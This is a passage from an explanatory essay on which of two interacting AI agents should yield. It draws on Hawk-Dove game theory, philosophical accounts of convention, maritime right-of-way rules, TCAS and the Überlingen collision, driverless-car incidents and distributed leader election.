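# Which AI agent should yield: duties that differ by role when agents interact

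## What is a duty to yield, and why give two agents different duties?

Suppose two AI coding agents both set out to rewrite the same file in a shared repository. If both go ahead, one version overwrites the other, or the two conflict and someone has to repair the result. If each waits for the other, the file never gets rewritten. Things go well only when one agent goes first and the other waits. A duty to yield is an obligation to be the one that waits. A role-based rule gives that duty to one agent and a different duty to the other, as right-of-way rules do for ships and cars.

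An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task by editing files, running programs, sending messages or buying things without asking a person to approve each step. Today it is usually a large language model with access to tools. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Two agents working in one repository may have the same principal or different ones.

Coding agents already get in each other's way. They can write, test and submit pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) without waiting for a human, according to *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026). Two such requests can edit the same file, do the same job twice in different files, or merge cleanly as text and still break the program. Lists of edited files don't reveal every conflict. In a sample of 715 pairs of requests,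 47.3% of the textual conflicts arose between requests that had no edited file in common, when each was compared with its own starting version. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) cites recent studies in which simultaneous edits and merge conflicts remained a primary cause of failure, at least in systems that did not explicitly include human programmers' version-control practices. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) found that none of the first wave of frameworks for running several language-model agents together, including AutoGen and MetaGPT, guarantees that agents working at the same time won't edit the same files.

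A small program called *dibs* already offers one remedy by having a coding agent claim a file before editing it. Other agents can look up the claim, the reason for it and when it expires, and the tool can block a conflicting edit. In effect, the first agent to claim the file goes ahead and the second waits.

A collision happens when both sides go ahead, whether the damage is to vehicles, money or shared work. A deadlock happens when neither goes ahead because each waits for the other. A role is a position in an encounter, such as first to arrive or buyer, that a rule uses to tell the two sides apart. A role-asymmetric duty is an obligation that an agent has because of its role, while the other side has a different obligation. The agent with the duty to give way is the yielding side, and the other is the priority side. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that each agent follows because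 it expects the others to follow it, though another pattern would also have worked.

### The problem without roles

The Hawk-Dove game is a small model of this situation. Biologists apply it to animals contesting a territory or a mate. It is closely related to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In Hawk-Dove, each side chooses to insist (Hawk) or yield (Dove) without knowing the other's choice. The prize is worth V, and the loser of a fight suffers harm of size C.

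Let V = 4 and C = 10. For the coding agents, 4 might stand for the value of getting one's own rewrite in, and 10 for the cost of untangling ruined work. The payoffs to one agent are then:

| | The other insists | The other yields |
|---|---|---|
| Insist | −3 | 4 |
| Yield | 0 | 2 |

The −3 is the average of winning 4 and losing 10, with an even chance of each. Two agents that both yield split the prize, or settle it by chance with no penalty, and get an average of 2 each.

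Neither fixed habit can last in a population of such agents. Where everyone yields, a lone insister collects 4 per meeting while the rest get 2. Where everyone insists, a lone yielder gets 0 while the rest get −3. To find the point of balance, suppose that every agent insists with probability p. Against such an opponent:

- insisting pays −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p
- yielding pays 0p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p

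The payoffs from insisting and yielding are equal when p = 0.4, which is V/C. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, derived this result in general form and showed that the balance is stable. If fewer than 40% of agents insist, insisting has the higher payoff and more agents start doing it; above 40%, yielding has the higher payoff.

At this balance, both agents insist in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of meetings, and those meetings end in a fight. The average payoff is 2 − 2(0.4) = 1.2. Without fights it would be 2, so the agents lose 40% of what they could gain.

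The model also understates the harm of deadlock, because in it two agents that both yield still share the prize. In practice, neither agent gains anything from a file that nobody edits. If mutual yielding has a payoff of 0 instead of 2, the point of balance moves to p = 4/7. Nearly a third of meetings then end in a fight, another 18% end in deadlock, and the average payoff falls to 0.

### What a role changes

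Agents can avoid fights if they have a way to tell themselves apart. Under the rule "first to arrive goes ahead", the first agent insists and the second yields, so the first gets 4 and the second gets 0. An agent that arrives first half the time averages 2, up from 1.2 without the rule.

Self-interest is enough to hold this arrangement together. The second agent faces an opponent that is going to insist, so it can have 0 by yielding or −3 by insisting. The first agent faces an opponent that is going to yield, so it can have 4 by insisting or 2 by yielding. Each does best by playing its part as long as it expects the other to do the same. Suppose that everyone else keeps the rule and one agent tries something different, arriving first in half its meetings:

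| What the one agent does | Its average payoff |
|---|---|
| Keeps the rule | 2 |
| Always yields | 1 |
| Ignores roles and insists 40% of the time | 0.8 |
| Always insists | 0.5 |
| Yields when first, insists when second | −0.5 |

The rule can also get started with only a few agents. In a population where agents still insist at random 40% of the time, an agent that goes by arrival order earns 1.2 against the others, the same as they earn against each other. When it meets another agent that goes by arrival order, it earns 2. A few such agents will therefore do better than the rest if they sometimes meet.

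A second argument for different duties does not depend on selfishness. Suppose that, in the harsher version of the game, where a deadlock is worth 0, a developer can make every agent obey any instruction to the letter. The developer gives both sides the same instruction, with no mention of roles. "Always insist" produces collisions and "always yield" produces deadlocks. A good outcome requires the two sides to act differently, which they can do only by chance, if each tosses its own weighted coin. The best weighting is to insist with probability 2/7. The average payoff is then about 0.57, with a deadlock in half of all meetings and a collision in 8%. Under the arrival rule, the same obedient agents average 2.

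### Almost any visible difference will do

Maynard Smith and Parker argued that a difference between two contestants can settle a contest even if it affects neither what they stand to gain nor their chances in a fight. They called such a difference an uncorrelated asymmetry and used "discoverer" and "latecomer" as their example. They admitted that a pure case probably does not exist, since nearly every real difference has some small effect on gains or fighting chances. For instance, the first agent to reach a file may have started work, and so have more to lose.

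Their test was whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning that once everyone in a population has adopted it, no rare alternative can do better. Software agents don't reproduce, but the test still applies to them at least roughly, because developers keep the settings that do well and drop the rest, and learning agents shift towards whatever earns more reward. When V is smaller than C, "insist if first, yield if second" passes the test. Biologists call this the bourgeois strategy, because the roles in their examples usually depend on who owns a territory.

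The opposite rule, "yield if first, insist if second," works equally well in the calculations above, although it sounds perverse because every newcomer would push the earlier arrival aside. Swapping the labels changes nothing else, so there are still no fights, the average is still 2, and no agent gains by breaking the rule.

A stable rule can also give the prize to the agent that values it less. Suppose that the first agent values the file at 6 and the second at 2, and that losing a fight still means a loss of 10. Under the reversed rule, the second agent takes the file. The first agent could challenge it, but an even chance of winning 6 or losing 10 averages −2, which is worse than the 0 it gets by yielding, so the rule remains stable. Maynard Smith and Parker called strategies of this sort "paradoxical". They found a reason to expect few of them in nature. In a waiting contest, a population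 that starts out ignoring the difference in value will evolve towards the rule that favours the agent that values the prize more. A rule that somebody writes and installs has not gone through this selection. Its stability is therefore no evidence that it is fair, and choosing a fair rule requires a separate standard.

Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, stress that either rule is stable only if fighting does enough damage. If C falls from 10 to 3 in the example, a fight averages (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5, which beats the 0 from yielding, so the second agent no longer has a selfish reason to wait. As tools get better at repairing clashes between coding agents, this incentive to follow the rule will weaken, though the rule will also matter less because clashes will do less damage.

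Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, raised a more serious objection. The arithmetic so far treats V and C as fixed, but Grafen argued that they depend on the rule itself. Suppose animals need a territory to breed, hold territories for a long time and respect ownership. An animal without a territory then has almost no chance of breeding if it follows the rule, so it loses very little even if it dies fighting. Its C falls towards zero, V < C no longer holds, and it attacks. Grafen called this the desperado effect, and he called a difference divisive if respecting it leaves some individuals on the losing side for good.

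Adult size is divisive because the smallest animal will never be the larger one, whereas giving way to one's elders is not, since the young grow old. Grafen also allowed that the bourgeois strategy could survive among speckled wood butterflies, which hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor. The patches vanish and new ones appear within hours, so a butterfly without one has good reason to move on instead of fighting.

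File claims look more like sunlight than like territory, because they are short and an agent that arrives late today may be first tomorrow. By Grafen's reasoning, if priority went instead to agents on the most expensive service plan, a principal whose agent always lost would have little reason to let it keep yielding, particularly if the stakes were high.

This assumes that both agents know their roles. Maynard Smith and Parker expected fights to return when that information is imperfect.

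### The traffic light as a common signal

Arrival order does the same job as a traffic light. Drivers at a crossing do not need to negotiate, because both act on a signal that gives them different instructions. Robert Aumann gave this idea its general form, the correlated equilibrium. As Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, describes it, chance picks a combination of actions and suggests to each player its own part. The combination of suggestions is an equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring its suggestion while the others follow theirs. In symbols, for each player i, each suggested action a and each alternative b,

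E[uᵢ(a, others' actions) | a] ≥ E[uᵢ(b, others' actions) | a]

where uᵢ is the player's payoff and E[… | a] is the average over everything that could still be true, given that the player's own suggestion was a.

*Correlated Equilibria* (Roth, 2017) works through the crossing with numbers. A driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and if both go, each gets −100. Without a signal, the balanced strategy is for each driver to stop with probability 100/101. Both then stop about 98% of the time, they crash about once in ten thousand meetings, and their average payoff is 0. The light shows green to one driver and red to the other, with even odds. If each expects the other to follow the light, the driver with red does better by stopping (0 instead of −100) and the driver with green does better by going (1 instead of 0). Both therefore follow the light, and each averages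 0.5.

The comparison also shows that a strict "one goes, one waits" rule is not always the best signal. Aumann's example is a version of Chicken in which two yielders get 6 each, a lone insister gets 7 while the yielder gets 2, and two insisters get nothing. Independent random choice earns each player about 4.67 on average, slightly more than the 4.5 from an arrival rule. Aumann's device picks with equal probability among three combinations: both yield, only the first player insists, or only the second does. Each player learns only their own part. A player told to yield considers the other equally likely to have been told to yield or to insist. Yielding then has an expected payoff of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, compared with (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 for insisting, so the player complies. With this device, each player averages 5.

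The difference comes from how much two agents earn when both yield. In Aumann's game, they earn a total of 12 if both yield and 9 if only one does. In the Hawk-Dove example, the total is 4 either way, and when two agents both leave a file unedited, it is 0. An arrival rule suits cases where one agent should go ahead, but it wastes value where both should yield.

Skyrms (2023) notes that some correlated conventions, which rely on such signals, give everyone a better outcome than any convention under the philosopher David Lewis's older definition, and that participants in laboratory experiments learn them.

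### From convention to duty

Lewis's 1969 analysis of convention is still the usual starting point. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes it, a regularity is a convention in a group when everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Everyone must also prefer general conformity if nearly all the others conform, and there must be another regularity that would have worked as well. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right fits this definition, as would a rule for two people whose phone call drops, such as "whoever placed the call rings back". Each would rather the other paid for the call, but both prefer any working rule to two busy signals.

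The economist Robert Sugden pointed out that rules about possession do not fit a definition that requires people to want each other to conform. *Spontaneous Order* (Sugden 1989) opens with an unwritten rule in a Yorkshire fishing village, where whoever was first onto a stretch of shore after high tide could take the driftwood. Latecomers respected the rule, but it would be odd to claim that they wanted the first arrival to take the wood. Similarly, in the Hawk-Dove game, a yielding agent gets 0 if the priority side insists as the rule allows, and 2 if the priority side breaks the rule and yields as well, so it follows the rule while hoping that the other side will not. Sugden therefore dropped the requirement and widened the definition to cover any stable pattern that has a stable alternative. Yielding rules fit only the wider definition, because one side loses in every encounter.

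Sugden also tried to explain how people settle on one rule when several would work. He considers which of two drivers gives way at a narrow bridge, and suggests that "first come, first served" spreads by analogy, because people who know the rule from one setting recognise it in the next (quoted at length in Collins, 2013, *Spontaneous order*). Lewis similarly thought that people settle on the option that stands out, often because it has worked before, and that each success makes it stand out more.

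So far, an agent that insists out of turn has only made a poor choice and received −3. If it had a duty to yield, others could also blame it, or whoever answers for it, for the breach. Lewis thought that conventions tend to turn into duties of this kind. Once a pattern is established, a person who breaks it acts against their own interest and against what others expect and want, and the others respond with reproach, distrust or punishment. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this need not happen, because rational agents could keep up a convention indefinitely without regarding it as binding or enforcing it. For her, a convention in the everyday sense is a principle that a group has jointly accepted, and its members owe each other compliance for that reason.

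Gilbert's point applies to AI agents to some extent. Two programs that yield by arrival order because it benefits them have a convention in Sugden's sense, but their behaviour doesn't make either accountable to the other. Somebody has to make them accountable, and in practice the blame would fall on a principal or a developer.

A duty to yield differs from a convention when the second agent doubts that the first will insist. Suppose the second agent has noticed that first arrivals often give up when challenged, and let q be the probability that this one will insist. The second agent's expected payoff is 4 − 7q from insisting and 2 − 2q from yielding, so it does better by insisting whenever q is below 0.4. The convention then gives it no reason to wait, but a duty to yield still applies, since the other agent's timidity does not cancel it. If breaches also carry a penalty of 2 or more, insisting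 out of turn is never the better choice, whatever the value of q, so the rule no longer depends on what the agents expect of each other. An agent might still calculate that some prize is large enough to outweigh the penalty, but it would breach its duty by insisting even if it accepted the penalty.

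## What do right-of-way rules require of each side?

Ships follow the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs. The U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* sets out the full text next to the rules for American inland waters. The regulations give each ship in an encounter its own duty. They also cover cases where the other ship neglects its duty or a crew can't tell which duty it has.

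### How a ship finds out its role

A role test is how an agent determines its role in an encounter. For ships in sight of each other, the main test is the direction of approach.

Under Rule 13, a ship overtaking another must keep clear of it. A ship is overtaking if it comes up on the other from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the line pointing straight out from its side. Under Rule 15, when the paths of two ships under engine power cross with a risk of collision, the ship that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way and, if it can, avoid passing ahead. Under Rule 14, ships under engine power that meet head-on or nearly so must each turn to starboard, so that they pass left side to left side.

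At night, crews can tell which role they have largely from the lights that ships carry. A green light on the starboard side and a red one on the port (left) side each shine from dead ahead to 22.5 degrees behind the beam, and a white sternlight covers the remaining 135 degrees. A watch officer who sees only the white sternlight is overtaking. One who sees red and green together is meeting the other ship head-on. In a crossing, the crew that must give way usually sees the other ship's red light, while the other crew sees green.

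Under Rule 13(d), an overtaking ship must keep clear of the slower ship until it is finally past, however the angle between them changes. If a fast ship comes up from behind and draws level on the slower ship's starboard side, their positions alone would suggest a crossing in which the slower ship had to give way. The rule keeps that duty on the faster ship, which could otherwise escape it by speeding up.

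The head-on rule gives both ships the same duty, to turn to starboard, so it looks like an exception to the earlier point that two agents with identical instructions can coordinate only by chance. The rule works because each ship measures starboard from its own bow, so two ships that face each other move apart when both turn right. Two coding agents that want the same file can't use this method because the instruction "wait" has no direction.

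A crew has to notice the danger before it can carry out any of these duties. Under Rule 7, it must assume a risk of collision if the compass bearing of an approaching ship does not appreciably change, because a ship that stays in the same direction as it gets closer is heading for the same spot. The UK Supreme Court decided in 2021 that the crossing rules can apply even if the ship that must give way is on an erratic course, as long as both crews can tell that the bearing is staying steady over time.

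### Priority is also a duty

The give-way vessel must keep clear of the other ship, the stand-on vessel, which Rule 17 requires to keep its course and speed. Older American texts called the two ships "burdened" and "privileged", which was misleading because the privileged ship also has a duty. Practical Boat Owner's *Stand-on vessel* explains that the stand-on vessel is easy to avoid if it holds its course, whereas the ships could collide if both changed course.

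In the file example, two agents that both yield get nothing done, but two ships that both yield can end up back on a collision course. If two ships are each 3 nautical miles from the point where their paths cross, and each is doing 12 knots, both will arrive in 15 minutes. If the give-way vessel slows to 8 knots, it will arrive after 22.5 minutes, when the stand-on vessel, still doing 12 knots, will be 1.5 nautical miles past the crossing point. But if the stand-on vessel's captain also slows to 8 knots out of courtesy, both ships will again arrive together.

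The give-way vessel has to be predictable as well. Rule 16 requires it to take "early and substantial action to keep well clear". Under Rule 8, a change of course or speed should be large enough for the other crew to notice readily by eye or on radar, and ships should avoid a series of small changes. A five-degree turn to starboard may be enough to avoid a collision, but the other ship's officer can't tell that it is, and may doubt that the vessel is giving way at all.

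The stand-on vessel's duty changes as the danger grows:

| Situation | Give-way vessel | Stand-on vessel |
|---|---|---|
| The ships risk colliding | Must act early and substantially | Must keep course and speed |
| The give-way vessel is evidently not acting properly | Must still keep clear | May manoeuvre to avoid a collision |
| The give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision by itself | Must still keep clear | Must do whatever will best help to avoid a collision |

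So the same ship must first hold its course, then may swerve, and finally must swerve. It has to hold course at first so that the give-way vessel's crew can predict its path. If that duty never ended, the ship would run into a give-way vessel whose crew had fallen asleep.

The middle stage is the weak point. The rule gives no distance or time at which it begins, so the stand-on captain has to judge when the other crew has waited too long. If that crew acts a moment later, both ships turn at once. Rule 17(c) reduces this danger in a crossing, where a stand-on vessel that acts at this stage should not turn to port for a ship on its own port side if it can avoid it. The late give-way vessel will probably turn to starboard to pass behind, and a turn to port would take the stand-on vessel towards the same water. If the stand-on vessel follows the rule, the ships' most likely moves are compatible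 even when neither crew can tell what the other is about to do.

Neither ship can use the other's fault as a complete excuse. The give-way vessel must still keep out of the way after the stand-on vessel begins to manoeuvre. Under Rule 2, nothing in the rules excuses a crew that neglects ordinary seamanship, and a ship may depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger.

### Who can get out of the way?

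Direction of approach is a poor test if one of the ships can't steer. Rule 18 therefore ranks ships by type. A ship under engine power keeps clear of a sailing vessel, and both keep clear of a vessel that is fishing with gear that hampers it. All three keep clear of a vessel "not under command", meaning one that some exceptional circumstance has left unable to manoeuvre, and of one whose work restricts its movements, such as a cable layer. The yielding duty falls on the side that can more easily carry it out. (Britain's Highway Code also ranks road users, but by how much harm they can do.)

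In Maynard Smith and Parker's terms, a difference in ability to maneuver is correlated, because it directly affects how hard it would be for each side to yield. A ship that has lost its rudder cannot yield, so a rule requiring it to would fail even if everyone understood the rule perfectly.

The ranking has exceptions. The overtaking rule takes precedence, so a yacht under sail must keep clear of a tanker it is overtaking. In a narrow channel, a sailing vessel or one shorter than 20 metres must not impede a ship that can navigate safely only inside the channel. Unless a ship is unable to manoeuvre or restricted in its ability to do so, it must also try not to impede a vessel that is too deep in the water to leave its course safely. Each of these duties depends on what a ship can do in that particular place, since a yacht's advantage in manoeuvrability over a tanker is even greater in a channel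 than in open water.

Two ships of the same type are equal in this ranking, so which one gives way depends on their direction of approach. For two sailing vessels, it depends on the wind instead. If they have the wind on different sides, the one with the wind on its port side gives way. If they have it on the same side, the one farther upwind gives way.

### What to do when in doubt

A role test is no use to a crew that cannot carry it out. The COLREGs have an answer for several kinds of doubt:

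- A crew unsure whether there is a risk of collision must assume that there is.
- A crew unsure whether its ship is overtaking must assume that it is, and keep clear.
- A crew unsure whether it is meeting another ship head-on must assume that it is, and turn to starboard.
- A sailing vessel with the wind on its port side that can't tell which side a vessel to windward has the wind on must keep clear.

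The second of these is an old rule. According to an earlier version quoted in *Overtaking situation* (1940), the rule exists because the crew of an overtaking vessel cannot always be certain by day whether their vessel is ahead of or behind the dividing line. At night the lights mark the line, but imperfectly.

Assuming the worst when in doubt is not always safe, but these defaults were designed so that two crews following them don't get in each other's way. In overtaking, only the crew coming up from behind can be unsure whether it is overtaking or crossing. It assumes it is overtaking, and no matching rule makes the crew in front assume that role too. The sailing rule also applies to only one of the two vessels. In the head-on case, both crews may be in doubt, but then both turn to starboard and pass safely.

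Right-of-way rules can still fail if one of the crews is confident and mistaken. In 1956 the liner *Andrea Doria* turned to port as the *Stockholm* turned to starboard, and the two collided. There is also a risk when a crew that is unsure whether it is overtaking keeps clear, and the crew in front also gives way because it believes the ships are crossing. But two ships on nearly parallel courses close slowly. A ship doing 16 knots takes about half an hour to make up 2 miles on one doing 12, which leaves time to correct a misunderstanding.

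A ship can yield without stopping. It makes a detour, the angles change, and any doubt about who has priority usually clears up. Suppose instead that coding agents use the default "if unsure who has priority, wait", and that each agent is unsure in 5% of encounters. If the agent that should yield is unsure, nothing changes, because it was going to wait anyway. If the agent with priority is unsure, both wait. The result is a deadlock in 5% of encounters, and waiting longer doesn't end it, because the file and the evidence about who was first are the same ten minutes later. The opposite default, "if unsure, go ahead", produces a collision in 5% of encounters, when the agent that should yield is unsure. The choice of default therefore only determines which kind of failure occurs, and "wait" is better only if a deadlock does little harm or something else will end it.

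The COLREGs' Rules 11 to 18 apply only to ships in sight of each other, meaning that one can be seen by eye from the other. For ships in or near fog that have not sighted each other, Rule 19 has no stand-on vessel, so both sides have a duty to be careful. A crew that detects another ship by radar alone, and finds that a collision or a close encounter threatens, must take avoiding action in good time, whichever side the other ship is on. If it changes course, it should avoid turning to port for a ship ahead, unless it is overtaking that ship. This limit makes it less likely that the two ships will turn into each other. A crew that hears a fog signal ahead must slow to the minimum speed at which it can still steer, unless it has established that there is no risk, and must stop if necessary.

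### Opposite moves in the air

The rules of the air divide the duties in much the same way. The aircraft with the right of way must hold its heading and speed, and the other must keep clear. But airliners approach each other too fast for pilots to rely on their eyes, so air traffic controllers normally keep them apart, with the onboard Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a last resort. The current generation, TCAS II, directs one aircraft up and the other down instead of giving either the right of way.

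TCAS regularly queries nearby aircraft's transponders, the radio units that report their altitude. It divides the distance to another aircraft by their closing speed to get the time until they are closest. When that time becomes short, TCAS warns the crew of traffic. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". The pilot should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds.

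Two units agree on opposite advisories in three steps:

1. The first unit to identify a threat picks up or down from the positions and movements of the two aircraft. It then sends the other a message that rules out the same choice, and repeats it every second.
2. When the second unit identifies the threat, it checks for such a message. If it has received one, it normally takes the opposite direction.
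3. If both units choose at the same moment, before either has received a message, they may pick the same direction. The unit on the aircraft with the higher address then reverses its choice.

The address is an identification number built into each aircraft's transponder. This last step is a tie-break, used when the role test gives no answer or conflicting answers. As with arrival order, any difference between the units works if both units have that information and apply the same rule.

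Later versions also let the aircraft with the lower address reverse its direction if the situation changes after the first advisory. It tells the other aircraft, which then reverses as well. The units allow only one reversal per encounter, so the aircraft can't keep swapping directions until they meet.

A newer system, ACAS X, can replace TCAS, and ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* describes it as fully interoperable with the latest version of TCAS II. Interoperability is essential because the two aircraft must choose opposite maneuvers, and an airline can't choose what the other aircraft has installed. ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, coordinates its last-moment advisories the same way. It doesn't coordinate the guidance it gives earlier in an encounter, which is meant to keep aircraft well clear of each other.

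### Überlingen: two authorities, two instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near the German town of Überlingen on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board, although TCAS worked as designed on both. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft had been flying north and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger aircraft had been flying west, both at about 36,000 feet. The German air accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the last minute in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

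One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft while his colleague rested, a practice the company had tolerated for years on quiet nights. Maintenance had put the radar system into a reduced mode without its visual conflict warning, and the controller was busy at a second workstation with a third aircraft, a delayed Airbus. He noticed the danger too late to keep the two aircraft the prescribed distance apart.

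Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS warned both crews of traffic. Seven seconds later, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. As the controller finished speaking and the Tupolev's pilot pushed the nose down, TCAS issued a "descend" advisory in the Boeing and a "climb" advisory in the Tupolev. It assigned the descent to the Boeing because that plane had been lower, though only by about 50 feet.

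The Boeing's crew followed its advisory. In the Tupolev, the copilot, who had no official function on the flight, pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who had received no acknowledgement, then repeated his instruction, which seemed to confirm the captain's decision. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was ahead to their left. The Boeing's crew reported its descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but the Airbus's crew called on another frequency at that moment, and the controller missed the report.

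Either the controller or TCAS alone would probably have prevented the collision. According to the BFU, the controller's late instruction would still have worked if TCAS had not also directed the Boeing to descend. The investigators also assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. TCAS had coordinated its instructions to the two aircraft, whereas the controller had instructed only the Tupolev and did not know what instructions TCAS had issued to either crew.

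The Tupolev's operations manual gave the crew no clear way to choose between the controller and TCAS. It described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions, yet it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which readers could take to mean that the controller came first. International guidance left pilots to use their best judgement. A Russian national rule assigned roles by position instead. If two aircraft are on a collision course at the same height, the pilot who sees the other on the left descends, and the pilot who sees the other on the right climbs. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left, so this rule would also have had the Tupolev descend, although German rules applied in that airspace. The investigators counted the contradictory regulations among the systemic causes of the accident,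 and argued that the only permissible response to an advisory was to follow it at once.

International standards now put a TCAS advisory above a controller's instruction. Controllers still typically learn of an advisory only when the crew tells them, and under American guidance they must not contradict it after that. At Überlingen, the two aircraft were descending almost together, and TCAS could not reverse its advisories unless they were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Engineers have since changed TCAS, and version 7.1, whose standard dates from 2008, detects this kind of vertical chase and can reverse the advisories when one pilot does not comply.

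An AI agent can end up in the Tupolev crew's position if a coordination protocol requires it to go ahead and its principal tells it to wait. Each instruction may be sensible by itself, but the other agent has planned around the protocol and cannot know about the principal's message.

### Four cars and nobody to start

In many countries, a driver at a crossing without signs or signals must give way to traffic from the right. For two cars on different roads, this works like the crossing rule at sea. With four cars, it can fail even if every driver follows it.

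Suppose one car arrives from each direction at the same time, and all four are going straight. The driver from the south waits for the eastern car, which is on the right. For the same reason, the eastern driver waits for the northern car, the northern driver for the western car, and the western driver for the southern car. Each driver is waiting for another, so nobody may start. If the western car were missing, the northern car could go first, followed by the eastern and then the southern.

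"On the right of" does not put the cars in order from first to last. If each car had a unique number and the lowest always went first, exactly one car would go first at every crossing, however many arrived. TCAS addresses provide this kind of order. Four ships converging from four directions would face a circle similar to the cars', and each would also have contradictory duties, because it would have to give way to the ship on its right while holding its course for the ship on its left. The COLREGs avoid this problem mostly by describing encounters between two ships and leaving the rest to seamanship.

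When four cars reach an intersection together and each must yield to the car on its right, none has priority over all the others. Drivers usually resolve this when someone waves another car through. German traffic law provides for this by obliging drivers to give up their priority if the traffic situation requires it, but others may rely on this only after the drivers have come to an understanding. At American all-way stops, the first car to arrive goes first. If cars arrive together, the car on the right usually goes first, so four simultaneous arrivals create the same problem.

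### "Right of way is given, not taken"

In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, published a formal model of safe driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It defines, in terms a computer can check, when a car is behaving dangerously and what it must then do. One of its principles is that right of way is given, not taken. A green light does not entitle a car to drive into another that is still in the junction. If the other driver isn't going to yield, the car with priority must brake when braking can prevent a crash.

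The model makes "isn't going to yield" something that a car can calculate. Suppose that a driver approaches a junction at speed v. In the worst case, the car accelerates at rate a during a response time ρ before the driver brakes at rate b. The distance the car needs to stop is then

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

For a car doing 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), with a response time of half a second, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 7 + 0.25 + 28.1, or about 35 metres. If the yielding car gets closer to the line than this without slowing, the side with priority can no longer count on it to stop there and has to respond.

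The stand-on captain at sea faces the same question and has to use judgement to answer it. Mobileye's model uses a threshold instead, and at no stage lets the priority side choose whether to act. The result depends on how hard developers assume cars will brake. If they assume very gentle braking, the priority car will keep stopping for drivers who were about to yield, and those drivers may learn that they don't have to. Assuming hard braking makes the car respond later, with less room. The principle also doesn't resolve a deadlock in which four cars are each waiting for the next, because it tells them not to seize the right of way, which none of them is trying to do.

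### Driverless cars and ships in practice

Driverless cars now meet each other often enough for such cases to occur on public roads, but the best-known example was a small collision followed by a blockage. On 6 December 2025, a San Francisco resident filmed three Waymo driverless taxis blocking a dead-end street. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) described two that appeared to have hit each other and a third that had apparently stopped on sensing them. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* quoted Waymo as saying that two of its cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn. The incident shows that two cars from the same company can fail to keep out of each other's way, but it is not evidence that driverless cars have waited for each other in a circle.

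A power cut two weeks later came closer to a deadlock. Traffic lights went dark at major intersections in San Francisco on 20 December, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as an all-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and that the outage caused a surge in these requests. This cautious default causes little delay when one car uses it, but it blocked streets because many cars used it at once.

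Waymo has also had to decide what its cars should do when two rules conflict. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) gives the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane. The law forbids crossing a double yellow line, but it also forbids obstructing traffic. Waymo's cars now cross the line to get around the truck, as a human driver would. This settles which rule takes priority in that situation, much as aviation settled whether the controller or TCAS takes priority.

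In *From Human Negotiation to Agent Negotiation*, Jansen (2026) proposes going beyond fixed rules by having passengers' software agents negotiate merges and right of way under shared safety rules. Each agent would take into account how assertively its passenger likes to travel. Jansen argues for the idea in this position paper but does not test it. The safety rules would still have to specify who yields if the agents do not agree in time.

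At sea, the COLREGs apply to "every description of watercraft", so a ship without a crew is not exempt. But the rules assume people on board, since they require a look-out "by sight and hearing" and the precautions of ordinary seamanship. The stand-on and give-way roles begin only when someone can observe one ship visually from the other. In fog, the software on an autonomous ship must therefore switch from Rule 19, under which both ships act, to Rules 13 to 18, under which one may have to hold its course, as soon as the other ship comes into view. The text leaves unclear whether a ship counts as in view when a camera detects it through the mist before a human eye could. The International Maritime Organization's 2025 timetable provided for a voluntary code for autonomous ships in 2026 and a binding one in force from 2032.

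## How do computer protocols decide which side gives way?

Ships differ in their direction of approach and aircraft in their transponder addresses, but two computers running the same program may have no such difference. Around 1980, computer scientists proved that in some such cases no fixed program can decide which computer goes first.

### Identical machines stay identical

Dana Angluin's 1980 result concerns identical processors that have to elect a leader, so that exactly one ends in the state "leader" and the others end in the state "not leader". She showed that no single program can do this on rings of every size. University of Freiburg's *Leader Election* gives a short proof for processors that work in step:

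1. All the processors start in the same state.
2. Each sends the same messages to its neighbours, so each receives the same messages.
3. Each does the same calculation with the same information, so all of them finish the round in the same state.

The next round therefore begins just as the first did, and if one processor ever declares itself leader, they all do. Angluin's own argument requires less symmetry. Itai and Rodeh explain in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* that it uses a ring of four in which only the processors opposite each other stay in the same state. If one processor becomes leader, so does the one opposite it.

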